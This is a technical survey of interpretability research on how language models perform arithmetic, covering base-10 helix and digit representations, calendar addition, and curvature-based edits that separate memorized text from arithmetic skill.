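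The units column carries in about 59 percent of the base-9 sums that Wu and colleagues kept after filtering. In the other 41 percent, a model that used its decimal rules unchanged would get the last digit right but not the whole answer. GPT-4 got some of the sums right even without written steps, so it must have used more than unchanged decimal rules, perhaps a partial correction. If it sometimes applied only one of the two corrections, its wrong answers to 27 + 62 would include 90 and 99 as well as 89. Researchers could count these errors in the published responses, but a model that added by columns and left out the final carry could also write 90.

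Researchers have thus confirmed only one part of the base-9 prediction, the general drop in accuracy, and other explanations predict it too. No study appears to have recorded these neurons while a model adds in base 9. The closest evidence concerns calendars and clocks. Finding the month six months after August is like finding the last digit of a base-12 sum, because the count starts again after 12. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10 and then converts 14 to February. The model uses the same small group of neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers silenced 28 of these neurons, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 percent.

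Llama 3.1 8B answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly when the offset was at most 12 months. Most of its mistakes on offsets of up to one full cycle came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. For longer offsets, it often calculated the right sum but failed to convert it. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's activity from month questions it had answered wrongly into an addition problem, it gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time. The model could not do explicit arithmetic with remainders for 7, 12 or 24, so its skill with calendars did not extend to a general rule. A model might fail at base 9 in the same way, by finding the decimal sum and then converting it incorrectly.

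Networks trained in other bases can also learn rules suited to those bases. *Convergent Evolution* reports that models trained on addition in base 15 encoded remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, whereas models trained in base 10 encoded remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. The pattern was not as clear in every base, and in base 16 the probes did no better than chance.

### Predictions for rare operands

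According to the table in the first section, a model with decimal-only rules should be equally accurate on common and rare operands. That assumes the rules work equally well for every number, but neurons in real models have exceptions to their rules. If they respond less reliably to rare numbers, accuracy will depend on frequency even though the model has memorized no sums. This would fit Razeghi and colleagues' finding that frequency still affected accuracy after they removed the combinations GPT-J had most likely memorized.

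The rules should still limit the loss of accuracy on rare numbers, because a rare number shares its last digit and range with common ones. The last-digit rule for 23 × 18, for example, also applies to 13 × 8. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers should therefore be smaller for the last digit than for the whole answer. GPT-J's answer of 462 for 23 × 18 does not fit this well, because it is about the right size but has the wrong last digit (the correct answer is 414). A proper test would score the digits separately over all 5,000 products.

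Rare operands could also cause problems before they reach these neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that the attention heads that continue repeated text are less reliable at copying rare tokens, even though copying is the same task for every token. The heads that carry operands to the final position might have a similar weakness, but this evidence does not come from arithmetic.

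Researchers could test both possibilities in GPT-J because its training text is public, Razeghi and colleagues have counted how often numbers appear in it, and Nikankin and colleagues have identified the model's arithmetic neurons. If those neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly for 34 than for the more common 36, differences in how well the model learned its rules could explain part of the frequency gap. If they promoted it equally, the gap would need another explanation. No one appears to have made this comparison.

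## Number representations built on tens

To estimate a sum or find its last digit, a neuron needs inputs that carry that information. When 27 is a single token, the model has to learn its digits as properties of that token. Several studies have found that language models do this with patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. These patterns suit base-10 arithmetic but give little direct help in finding remainders after division by 9.

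### Storing a number as angles

On a dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 all sit at position 7 because the dial repeats every ten numbers. On a dial with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the point $(\cos(2\pi n/T),\ \sin(2\pi n/T))$.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a model's internal activity for a number with four such circles and a straight line for overall size:

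$$h(n) = C\left[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\right].$$

The bracket holds nine values, and the researchers fit the matrix $C$ to the activity. They call the resulting shape a generalized helix because a circle stretched along a line makes a helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle. For 27 + 62:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 62 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
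|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | 144° | 288° | Remainder 4 |
| 10 | 252° | 72° | 324° | Last digit 9 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 223.2° | 320.4° | Last two digits 89 |

The circle of ten drops any carry automatically. For 8 + 5, the angles are 288° and 180°, which add up to one full turn plus 108°, or position 3. A model that stores sines and cosines instead of angles could get the same result from the identity

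$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the matching one for the sine.

The smaller circles protect the answer against noise. The circle of 100 can identify 89 on its own, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 5° is enough to turn 89 into 88 or 90. On the circle of ten, neighboring digits are 36° apart, so the same error doesn't change the digit. Overlapping rules provide similar protection in the neurons that respond to ranges and digit patterns.

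### Errors in digits, not in size

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when the correct sum is 833, models more often give answers such as 633 or 823, with one wrong digit, than close answers such as 831 or 834. A model that stored each number as a single quantity would usually give the close answers. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors were in a single digit.

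They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units digit differed, 97 percent when the tens digit differed and 92 percent when the hundreds digit differed. If it had compared overall sizes, pairs that differed in the hundreds digit should have been the easiest.

These errors fit a digit-by-digit representation, but they do not show that the digits lie on circles. A model that adds by columns and forgets a carry is also off by exactly 10 or 100. Levy and Geva therefore trained probes to place each digit of a number on a circle, and tested them on numbers left out of the probes' training. All the numbers were between 1 and 2,000, and a probe's answer counted only if every digit was right. Accuracy, in percent and averaged over most of the layers, depended heavily on the base in which the probes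 tried to read the digits:

| Model | Base 5 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67 | 6 | 7 | 91 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 5 | 8 | 92 | 12 |

Mistral 7B has a token for each digit, while Llama 3 has one for each number up to 999, so the preference for base 10 does not depend on the tokenizer. Base 5 probably does well because 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit, whereas the last base-9 digit depends on every decimal digit. A probe that read all the other base-9 digits perfectly and guessed the last would score 11 percent, so scores of 7 and 8 percent are consistent with the probe having no usable information about that digit.

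To check whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit or subtract 5 from it. In a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", changing the tens digit should produce 325. Llama 3 8B gave the exact intended number only 10 to 15 percent of the time and came close about half the time. A similar change based on the number's overall size produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time. The circles thus affect the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also store the number in other ways.

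They also respond to Razeghi and colleagues' suggestion that models may not be reasoning. Llama 3 8B correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time, and there are about 10¹⁴ such sums, too many to appear in any training text. The model therefore can't be recalling whole problems, but it could still be recalling smaller steps, since adding one number at a time would need only tens of thousands of two-number sums.

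### What pretraining contributes

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for these patterns in the calculation itself. They took GPT-2-XL, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74 percent of new sums right. Partway through its layers, the model's top prediction was usually within 10 of the answer but seldom exact, and later layers corrected it.

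The researchers separated the model's activity into slow waves, which vary gradually with the size of the answer, and fast waves, which repeat every few numbers. They then removed one kind at a time from the output of the attention heads, the neurons or both. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Removed | From attention heads | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
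| Fast waves | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

When the low-frequency waves from the neurons were removed, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was usually correct. Removing the high-frequency waves from the attention heads caused errors of less than 6. The model evidently combined an estimate of the sum's size with its remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59.

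The fast waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on the sums alone, starting from random values, it reached 94.44 percent accuracy without developing them, and its wrong answers were often off by one. Pretraining made a larger difference for GPT-2-small, which reached only 53.95 percent without it. With fixed embeddings from a pretrained model and all other weights starting from random values, GPT-2-small reached 100 percent in all five runs.

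This is some of the clearest evidence about what a model learns from its training text. Each embedding represents a single number, so it cannot contain the sum of 27 and 62. GPT-2-small must have gained a useful arrangement of the numbers from the embeddings, so a model's accuracy can come from pretraining even if the model has not memorized any sums. The experiment transferred whole embeddings, so it does not isolate the effect of their periodic part.

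Zhou and colleagues also looked at the errors of models that had no extra training on addition. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 percent of cases for GPT-J, 87 percent for PaLM 2, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that all these models use similar waves. The error pattern is the only evidence of this for the commercial models, and it also fits ordinary column addition with a missed carry.

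### Does the model add angles?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether models use the helix to add numbers. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of sums of numbers below 100, respectively. In GPT-J, they ran a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity for that number with a reconstruction of the activity for the right one. A better reconstruction should raise the score of the right answer more.

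Copying all the original activity raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix, with its nine values, raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, and the researchers conclude that models may use additional structure for those tasks.

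In GPT-J, a small group of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two numbers to the position where the answer will appear. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80 percent of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted cosine curves preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

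Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm. They found the two operands represented on helices and, later in the computation, the sum on a helix. They did not observe the central step between them, but suppose that neurons apply trigonometric identities there. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

Nikankin and colleagues examined two of the same models and found heuristics instead of an algorithm. The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons, because if a neuron responds to every sum ending in 9, its response repeats with period 10. They differ over whether the neurons' combined effect amounts to a rotation. In either case, the method should work for any operand the model represents accurately, however rare.

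### Imprecise embeddings and rare numbers

Kadlčík and colleagues measured how precisely embeddings represent numbers in models with a token for every number from 0 to 999. Each number has only one embedding per model, so they trained their probe on some numbers and tested it on others. A probe based on sines and cosines did better than probes based on size, the logarithm of size or binary digits, except on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly follow this wave pattern. That model still got 99.95 percent of additions right, so accurate addition does not require the pattern in the embeddings.

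Kadlčík and colleagues then counted how many of the models' errors involved a number that the probe had misread. For addition, the share was 21 to 41 percent in three smaller OLMo 2 models, but only 1 to 8 percent in three Llama 3 models. Their conclusion that imprecision explains a large portion of errors therefore applies mainly to OLMo.

Even a small share of errors can be meaningful if few problems contain a misread number. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition operands ran from 1 to 499, so only 4 could appear. It was in about 0.4 percent of the addition problems but 4.6 percent of the errors, more than ten times as high a share. In subtraction, the numbers 4, 977 and 999 were in about 0.6 percent of problems and 0.4 percent of errors, so there was no sign of a link between misread numbers and errors.

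The researchers also adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers to fit the general pattern. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent in additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent in multiplications. Since nothing else in the model changed, the drop shows that imprecise embeddings caused some of the errors. The researchers call the scale of the experiment anecdotal, however.

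This could explain the frequency gaps that Razeghi and colleagues found if rare numbers have less precise embeddings. No study appears to have tested this by comparing the precision of each number's embedding with its count in the training text. The four misread numbers are weak evidence for this, since 0 and 4 are among the most common numbers. The probe may instead have misread 0 and 999 because they are at the ends of the range and have neighbors on only one side to guide it.

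*Convergent Evolution* examines frequency only for the number system as a whole. A plot of frequency against size peaks every ten numbers, at the round numbers. The model whose training text had its numbers redrawn at random, with the same frequencies, still had the same periodic signal in its embeddings, but a probe could no longer read remainders from them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the original model scored 85.4 for remainders on division by 10. Moving whole sequences of numbers into unrelated documents reduced this to 28.8, and preventing numbers from interacting with each other reduced it to 45.0.

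The frequencies alone can produce a pattern that looks like knowledge of last digits but is useless for arithmetic. The model learns the useful pattern from the surrounding words and other numbers nearby. A rare number might therefore have an imprecise embedding because the model has seen it in too few informative contexts, and extra mentions in uninformative ones might not help.

### Six months after August

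Calendar questions have a cycle of 12, so they can show whether a model switches to a different cycle when a task calls for one. Several experiments by Feucht and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by first computing the base-10 sum 6 + 8 = 14. It does this even though it stores months on their own circle, where moving half a turn from August would give the answer.

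For each task, they located the small part of the model's layer 18 activity that holds the sum, then copied it from one task to another. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It gave the predicted month about as often as it answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying from the August question into an ordinary sum led the model to answer 14. Two month questions with the same answer, March, led to different numbers. The one that passed the end of the year gave 15, and the other gave 3. The model had therefore not yet converted the sum to a month at layer 18.

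Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on ordinary addition only and used them to alter the model's answers about months. For example, four months after March is July, month 7. When they pushed the internal sum from 7 toward 6, the model's answer shifted toward June. They had to amplify the change tenfold, which suggests that these features do not fully control the answer. The circle of months became readable at the answer position only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

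The 28 neurons that perform the addition fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct position on a circle with that group's period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Silencing just those two made the model give more probability to neighboring answers with the wrong parity.

Errors in the conversion became more common as the sum grew. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68 percent when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31 percent when it was above 24. If the model had moved around a circle of 12, passing December should not have affected its accuracy.

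This is translation without written steps. Models also translate between bases when they reason in writing, so they could plausibly convert 27 + 62 in base 9 internally to the decimal sum 25 + 56 = 81.

But base 9 is harder in several ways. Only 12 months exist, each with a fixed number that texts mention constantly, while each of the 72 two-digit base-9 numerals already has a different everyday meaning. Converting the result is also harder, because a sum of two such numerals can reach 160, which is more than 17 times around a cycle of nine, and Llama 3.1 8B already failed on most months after two cycles. The researchers studied only this model and did not investigate how it converts 14 to February. They also could not explain how it numbers the days of the week, since the sums they recovered for weekdays were consistently too large by four.

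### A model trained on many bases

A network with the same general design can learn to take the base as a setting. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small models from scratch to give one digit of a number in a chosen base. For a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a position $D$ counted from the right starting at 0, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor N / B^D \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

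For 81 in base 9, this gives 0, 0 and 1 for positions 0, 1 and 2, which is the numeral 100 read from right to left. A model that can produce these digits can do the last part of a translation.

The models answered 99.83 percent of test questions correctly, averaged over three training runs. The test paired numbers with bases that never appeared together in training, so the models could not have recalled the answers. But each test number had appeared with other bases, and each test base with other numbers, often ones close to the test number. This resembles the easier of Hu and colleagues' two tests, in which the held-out sums were scattered. The result does not show that the models could handle a base or a range of numbers they had never seen.

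Darade and Thorat then asked whether the models follow the formula step by step. Probes could easily read the values of $B^D$ and $N/B^D$ at the token that gives the requested position, which suggested that the models do. But the probes could read some of these values almost as easily before the models had any training, so they were partly detecting how the network combines its inputs, not something it had learned.

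To see what the answer depends on, Darade and Thorat replaced the information passing from that token to the answer with information from another problem. If the other problem had a different number or a different base, the answer never changed. If it had a different position, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The token therefore supplied only the position, even though probes could read $N/B^D$ there. In a reduced network that kept about a fifth of the connections and was still 93 percent accurate, the number, the base and the position reached the answer by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat note that the final stage, which they did not decompose, might still carry out the formula in some way.

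The result is a reason for caution about every probe in this area. Levy and Geva's study partly addresses the concern, because the same kind of probe that recovered base-10 digits failed in base 9, so it was not simply extracting whatever it was trained to find.

### What base 9 would require

A model that adds by columns can read the digits of 27 and 62 from its base-10 circles, because the numerals look the same in every base. But the circles don't always give the correct digit when the model adds in base 9. On the circle of ten, 8 + 5 and 3 + 0 both end at position 3, but the correct base-9 digits are 4 and 3. The position alone does not show whether the sum has reached nine, so the model also has to use the size of the sum to decide whether to add a correction, a step it does not need in base 10.

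A model that translates instead reaches the value 81 and needs its remainder on division by 9. None of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 gives this directly. For example, 81 and 181 are at the same position on all four circles, but their remainders are 0 and 1. *Convergent Evolution* includes probe scores for several pretrained models, again with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect:

| Model | Remainder by 10 | Remainder by 8 | Remainder by 9 |
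|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.9 | 36.9 | −6.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.9 | 49.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 54.5 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 92.0 |

In all four models, remainders by 8 are easier to read than remainders by 9, partly because the last two decimal digits determine a number's remainder by 4. A probe that read this remainder and guessed the rest would score 43 for division by 8. This may also help explain why GPT-4 was much more accurate in base 8 than in base 9, a difference Wu and colleagues attributed to how common octal is. It would apply only if GPT-4 translated between bases, and would explain only part of the difference, since reading the remaining octal digits is a separate problem.

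A number's remainder on division by 9 can be read from the internal representations of DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the four models. If the lack of a readable remainder is the main obstacle to base-9 arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3 should lose less accuracy in base 9 than models like Llama 3 8B, although a larger model might do better for other reasons. Being able to read the remainder also does not show that the model uses it in a sum.

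The copying experiment that Feucht and colleagues used for months of the year could show how a model adds in base 9. Researchers would copy the model's activity after it has added 27 and 62 in base 9 into an ordinary base-10 sum. An answer of 81 would mean that the model had translated the operands into base 10 first. An answer of 89 would mean that it had added the numerals as if they were in base 10 and left any correction for later, while 100 would suggest that it had already done the sum in base 9. The experiment requires a model that gets enough base-9 sums right without written steps, so Llama 3.1 8B may not be suitable, given its trouble with explicit remainders.

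## Removing the weights used for memorized text

If a model answers sums from memory, removing the weights it uses for memorized text should make its arithmetic worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, deleted the parts of a language model's weights that mattered most for reciting memorized text. The model also lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy on most of the mathematical tasks, while its logical reasoning hardly changed. That could mean the model had memorized the answers to sums, but the method would also delete a correct rule for addition if the model used it for few texts.

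### Sharp and flat directions

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Training has already made the loss low, so most changes to the weights (the model's parameters) raise it. A direction is a way of changing many weights in fixed proportions. If moving a distance $d$ in some direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, then $c$ is the curvature in that direction. A small change that raises the loss a lot in a high-curvature direction would barely affect it in a low-curvature one.

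For a single memorized passage, the loss is very sharp in some directions, because a slight change to the weights that store the passage spoils the recitation. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's summary of its researchers' work, explains that these directions become flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. In a sample of 1,000 passages, a direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, which averages 1. A direction used for only one memorized passage might have a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest, which averages only 0.1.

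But a rule for carrying digits could end up there too. If it mattered in only two of the 1,000 passages, with a curvature of 50 in each, its average curvature would also be 0.1.

### What the edit deletes

Calculating the curvature for every combination of weights is impractical in a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. For each weight matrix $W$, they recorded the activity $a$ that entered it and the gradient $g$, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in the matrix's output. They then averaged over the sample:

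$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are the main patterns in the input, and the eigenvalues $\mu_j$ measure their strength. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are the output patterns that affect the loss, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one input pattern and writes one output pattern:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

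Each part is a matrix of rank one, and its approximate curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The researchers kept just enough of the highest-curvature parts to make up 60 percent of the total curvature, then set the others to zero. For example, if the $\lambda$ values are 3 and 1 and the $\mu$ values are 4 and 1, the four parts have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest already makes up 60 percent of the total, so the edit sets the other three to zero.

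In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, they edited three of the 32 layers (23 to 25), and only the two matrices that feed the neurons. They also edited a version with 1 billion parameters. To measure recitation, they gave each model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of famous historical quotes. The share of exact recitations, in percent, was:

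| Model | Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| 7B | Historical quotes | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| 1B | Training passages | 98.5 | 2.8 |
| 1B | Historical quotes | 98.5 | 27.7 |

The curvature calculation doesn't need a list of memorized passages, although the researchers used some such passages to choose which layers to edit. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that trains a model to forget a given set of passages. In the 7B model, BalancedSubnet cut recitation of similar passages to 6.0 percent but left 60.0 percent of the quotes intact. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, by about the same amount.

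### Arithmetic suffers and logic does not

Merullo and colleagues report task scores only for the 7B model. These are some of them, in percent:

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
| Trivia, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
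| Trivia, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Grade-school word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Exam questions in mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

The researchers also tested plain addition and subtraction of two-digit numbers. They report that the model kept 66 to 74 percent of its original accuracy on the math tasks in their main comparison. That range excludes multistep arithmetic, where the model kept only 40 percent.

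The gain on Boolean expressions is weaker evidence of intact logic than it seems, because in the paper's example the edited model gets the right answer by accident. Both the original and edited models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The original then gives a wrong final answer, while the edited model joins the parts with "and" instead of "or" and gets the right one.

BalancedSubnet did as much damage to general text prediction, but it lowered multistep arithmetic scores by only 2 points. This helps rule out the explanation that any edit this disruptive would ruin arithmetic. It also shows that a model can stop reciting many passages and still add. However, BalancedSubnet targets particular passages and leaves most famous quotes in place, so it might also leave memorized sums in place.

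### Where 20 + 80 + 160 goes wrong

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, correctly found 80 and 160, and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. It then answered 220 instead of 260.

The model made the error after interpreting the problem and choosing the operations. Only the tens digit of its answer, 220, is wrong, which is similar to the one-digit errors that Levy and Geva found in unedited models. But adding 80 and 160 and then subtracting 20 also gives 220, so the answer does not show which part of the calculation failed. Goodfire attributes the lower scores on math benchmarks largely to errors like this, based on examples rather than a count of errors by type.

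### Stored sums or rarely used rules

Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the 7B model had memorized the arithmetic problems or needed narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They found that two-digit arithmetic, like memorized passages, activates the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text does. But the flattest half contains so many directions that a sum and a memorized speech can both depend on it without using any of the same ones.

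Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers, months and hours, though they make up only about 0.2 percent of the neurons in their layer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* attributes this reuse to the limited number of parameters, which favors one mechanism for several related tasks. Deleting such a mechanism would badly damage arithmetic but leave most reasoning intact. The neurons that respond to ranges and digit patterns would be similarly vulnerable. No one has shown that the curvature edit removes either kind of neuron from OLMo-2, which is a different model from Llama.

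Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They trained an image classifier that also had to memorize 500 images of random noise, and calculated the curvature of each layer exactly instead of using K-FAC. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy stayed near its maximum on ordinary images but fell below 30 percent on the noise. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the ordinary images from the noise. They also showed that in a simple linear model, a weak but useful feature can blend into the directions that hold noise, so deleting those directions removes both. Arithmetic may be such a feature in a model trained mostly on prose.

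Operand frequency could help show whether the model stores individual sums or uses rules. If it stores each sum separately, common sums are used in more texts, so their directions should have higher average curvature and the edit should remove them less often. This would widen the performance gap between common and rare operands. If the edit removes rules, performance should fall about equally for operands that differ in frequency, such as 34 and 36, because the same rules apply to both.

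Merullo and colleagues checked the effect of frequency for facts but not for operands. They ranked relations, such as a country and its largest city, by a rough proxy for frequency taken from an earlier OLMo model. Accuracy on the most common relations changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78 percent of its original value. This pattern would be expected if facts are stored separately. OLMo-2's training text is public, so the same check is possible for operands.

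A frequency effect would still be ambiguous if the model represents rare numbers less precisely. Two other tests avoid this problem:

| Test | Edit removed stored sums | Edit removed shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Common and rare operands of similar size | Rare operands lose more | Similar losses |
| Random four-digit sums | Little change | Large loss |
| Curvature calculated from random sums instead of general text | Arithmetic still suffers | Arithmetic mostly survives |

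Four-digit sums are too numerous to memorize, unlike the two-digit problems that Merullo and colleagues used. The last test changes which directions count as widely used by calculating the curvature from a sample made up only of different sums. Every passage in that sample needs the rules for addition, so these become sharp directions, while each stored sum is still used in very few passages. The choice of sample can matter a lot. In one late layer of a classifier trained with some wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues found that the edit separated memorized labels from real knowledge much better when they calculated the curvature from correctly labeled images alone.

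### Planted addition pairs

Nobody knows which sums OLMo-2 had memorized. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* by choosing what their models would memorize. They trained GPT-2 from scratch, and fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to add four numbers from 1 to 999. Ten pairs of numbers were exceptions. When the last two numbers were 91 and 497, for instance, the training answer was a fixed code instead of the sum. Only 1 percent of the examples contained one of these pairs, but each appeared about 1,000 times as often as any other pair in the same position.

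The researchers stopped training when the model gave the code for some new problems with a planted pair and the correct sum for others. Sometimes swapping the first two numbers changed which answer it gave. The model's internal activity before and after such swaps differed little in the early layers but clearly in later ones. The researchers then shifted the activity of the neurons most closely associated with the difference. In GPT-2, this turned 70.3 percent of the code answers into sums and 67.6 percent of the sums into codes. In Llama, the figures were 92.3 and 66.7 percent.

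As a control, they shifted random neurons in Llama by random amounts, and the model never gave either answer. This suggests that the random shifts broke the model, so the control does not show that the choice of neurons was essential. A second Llama model, fine-tuned with a different random seed, provides better evidence. Shifting the neurons identified in the first model turned 77.1 percent of the second model's codes into sums.

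The experiment shows that a model can hold both a memorized response and a method of addition, and that changing its internal activity can switch between them. But it is a poor stand-in for remembering that 27 + 62 = 89. The planted answer is a code, so the neurons may distinguish codes from numbers rather than recall from calculation. The first two numbers can be anything, so the exception is closer to a small rule than to a stored problem. A planted pair also pulls the model away from the correct sum, whereas a genuinely memorized sum agrees with it.

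In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) created something closer to a memorized sum. They trained a small model on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. The model at first gave the correct sums even for these problems, and learned the wrong answers only later. After that, it still often computed the correct first digit partway through its layers, then replaced it near the last layer.

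The planted answer for 3536 + 4028 was 6108, instead of the correct 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. After the model memorized the wrong answer, the neuron's activity on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed much the same. The model had stored the exception by slightly altering neurons it also used to add, so deleting them would have damaged both the memorized answer and the model's ability to add.

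Smaller networks trained on remainders give mixed results. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network with wrong answers for 35 percent of its problems. When they removed the neurons whose weights were least periodic, the network lost many of the memorized wrong answers but still solved new problems. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used remainders after division by 113. Even when 80 percent of the training answers were wrong, keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights gave nearly perfect accuracy on new problems. Selecting whole neurons worked less well because the rule and the exceptions were spread across the same neurons. A method that works across neurons, such as the curvature edit, may therefore separate the rule from the exceptions better.

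In all these experiments with planted answers, however, the model learns mostly or only addition in training, so it uses the rules of addition often. Merullo and colleagues studied a similar case, an image model trained with 10 percent random labels. The curvature edit cut the model's recall of the random labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and the edited model gave the true label for 66.5 percent of those images. The same edit might well remove planted errors from a model trained only on sums and leave its addition intact. In OLMo-2, it could delete an equally general rule for addition, because few texts require addition.
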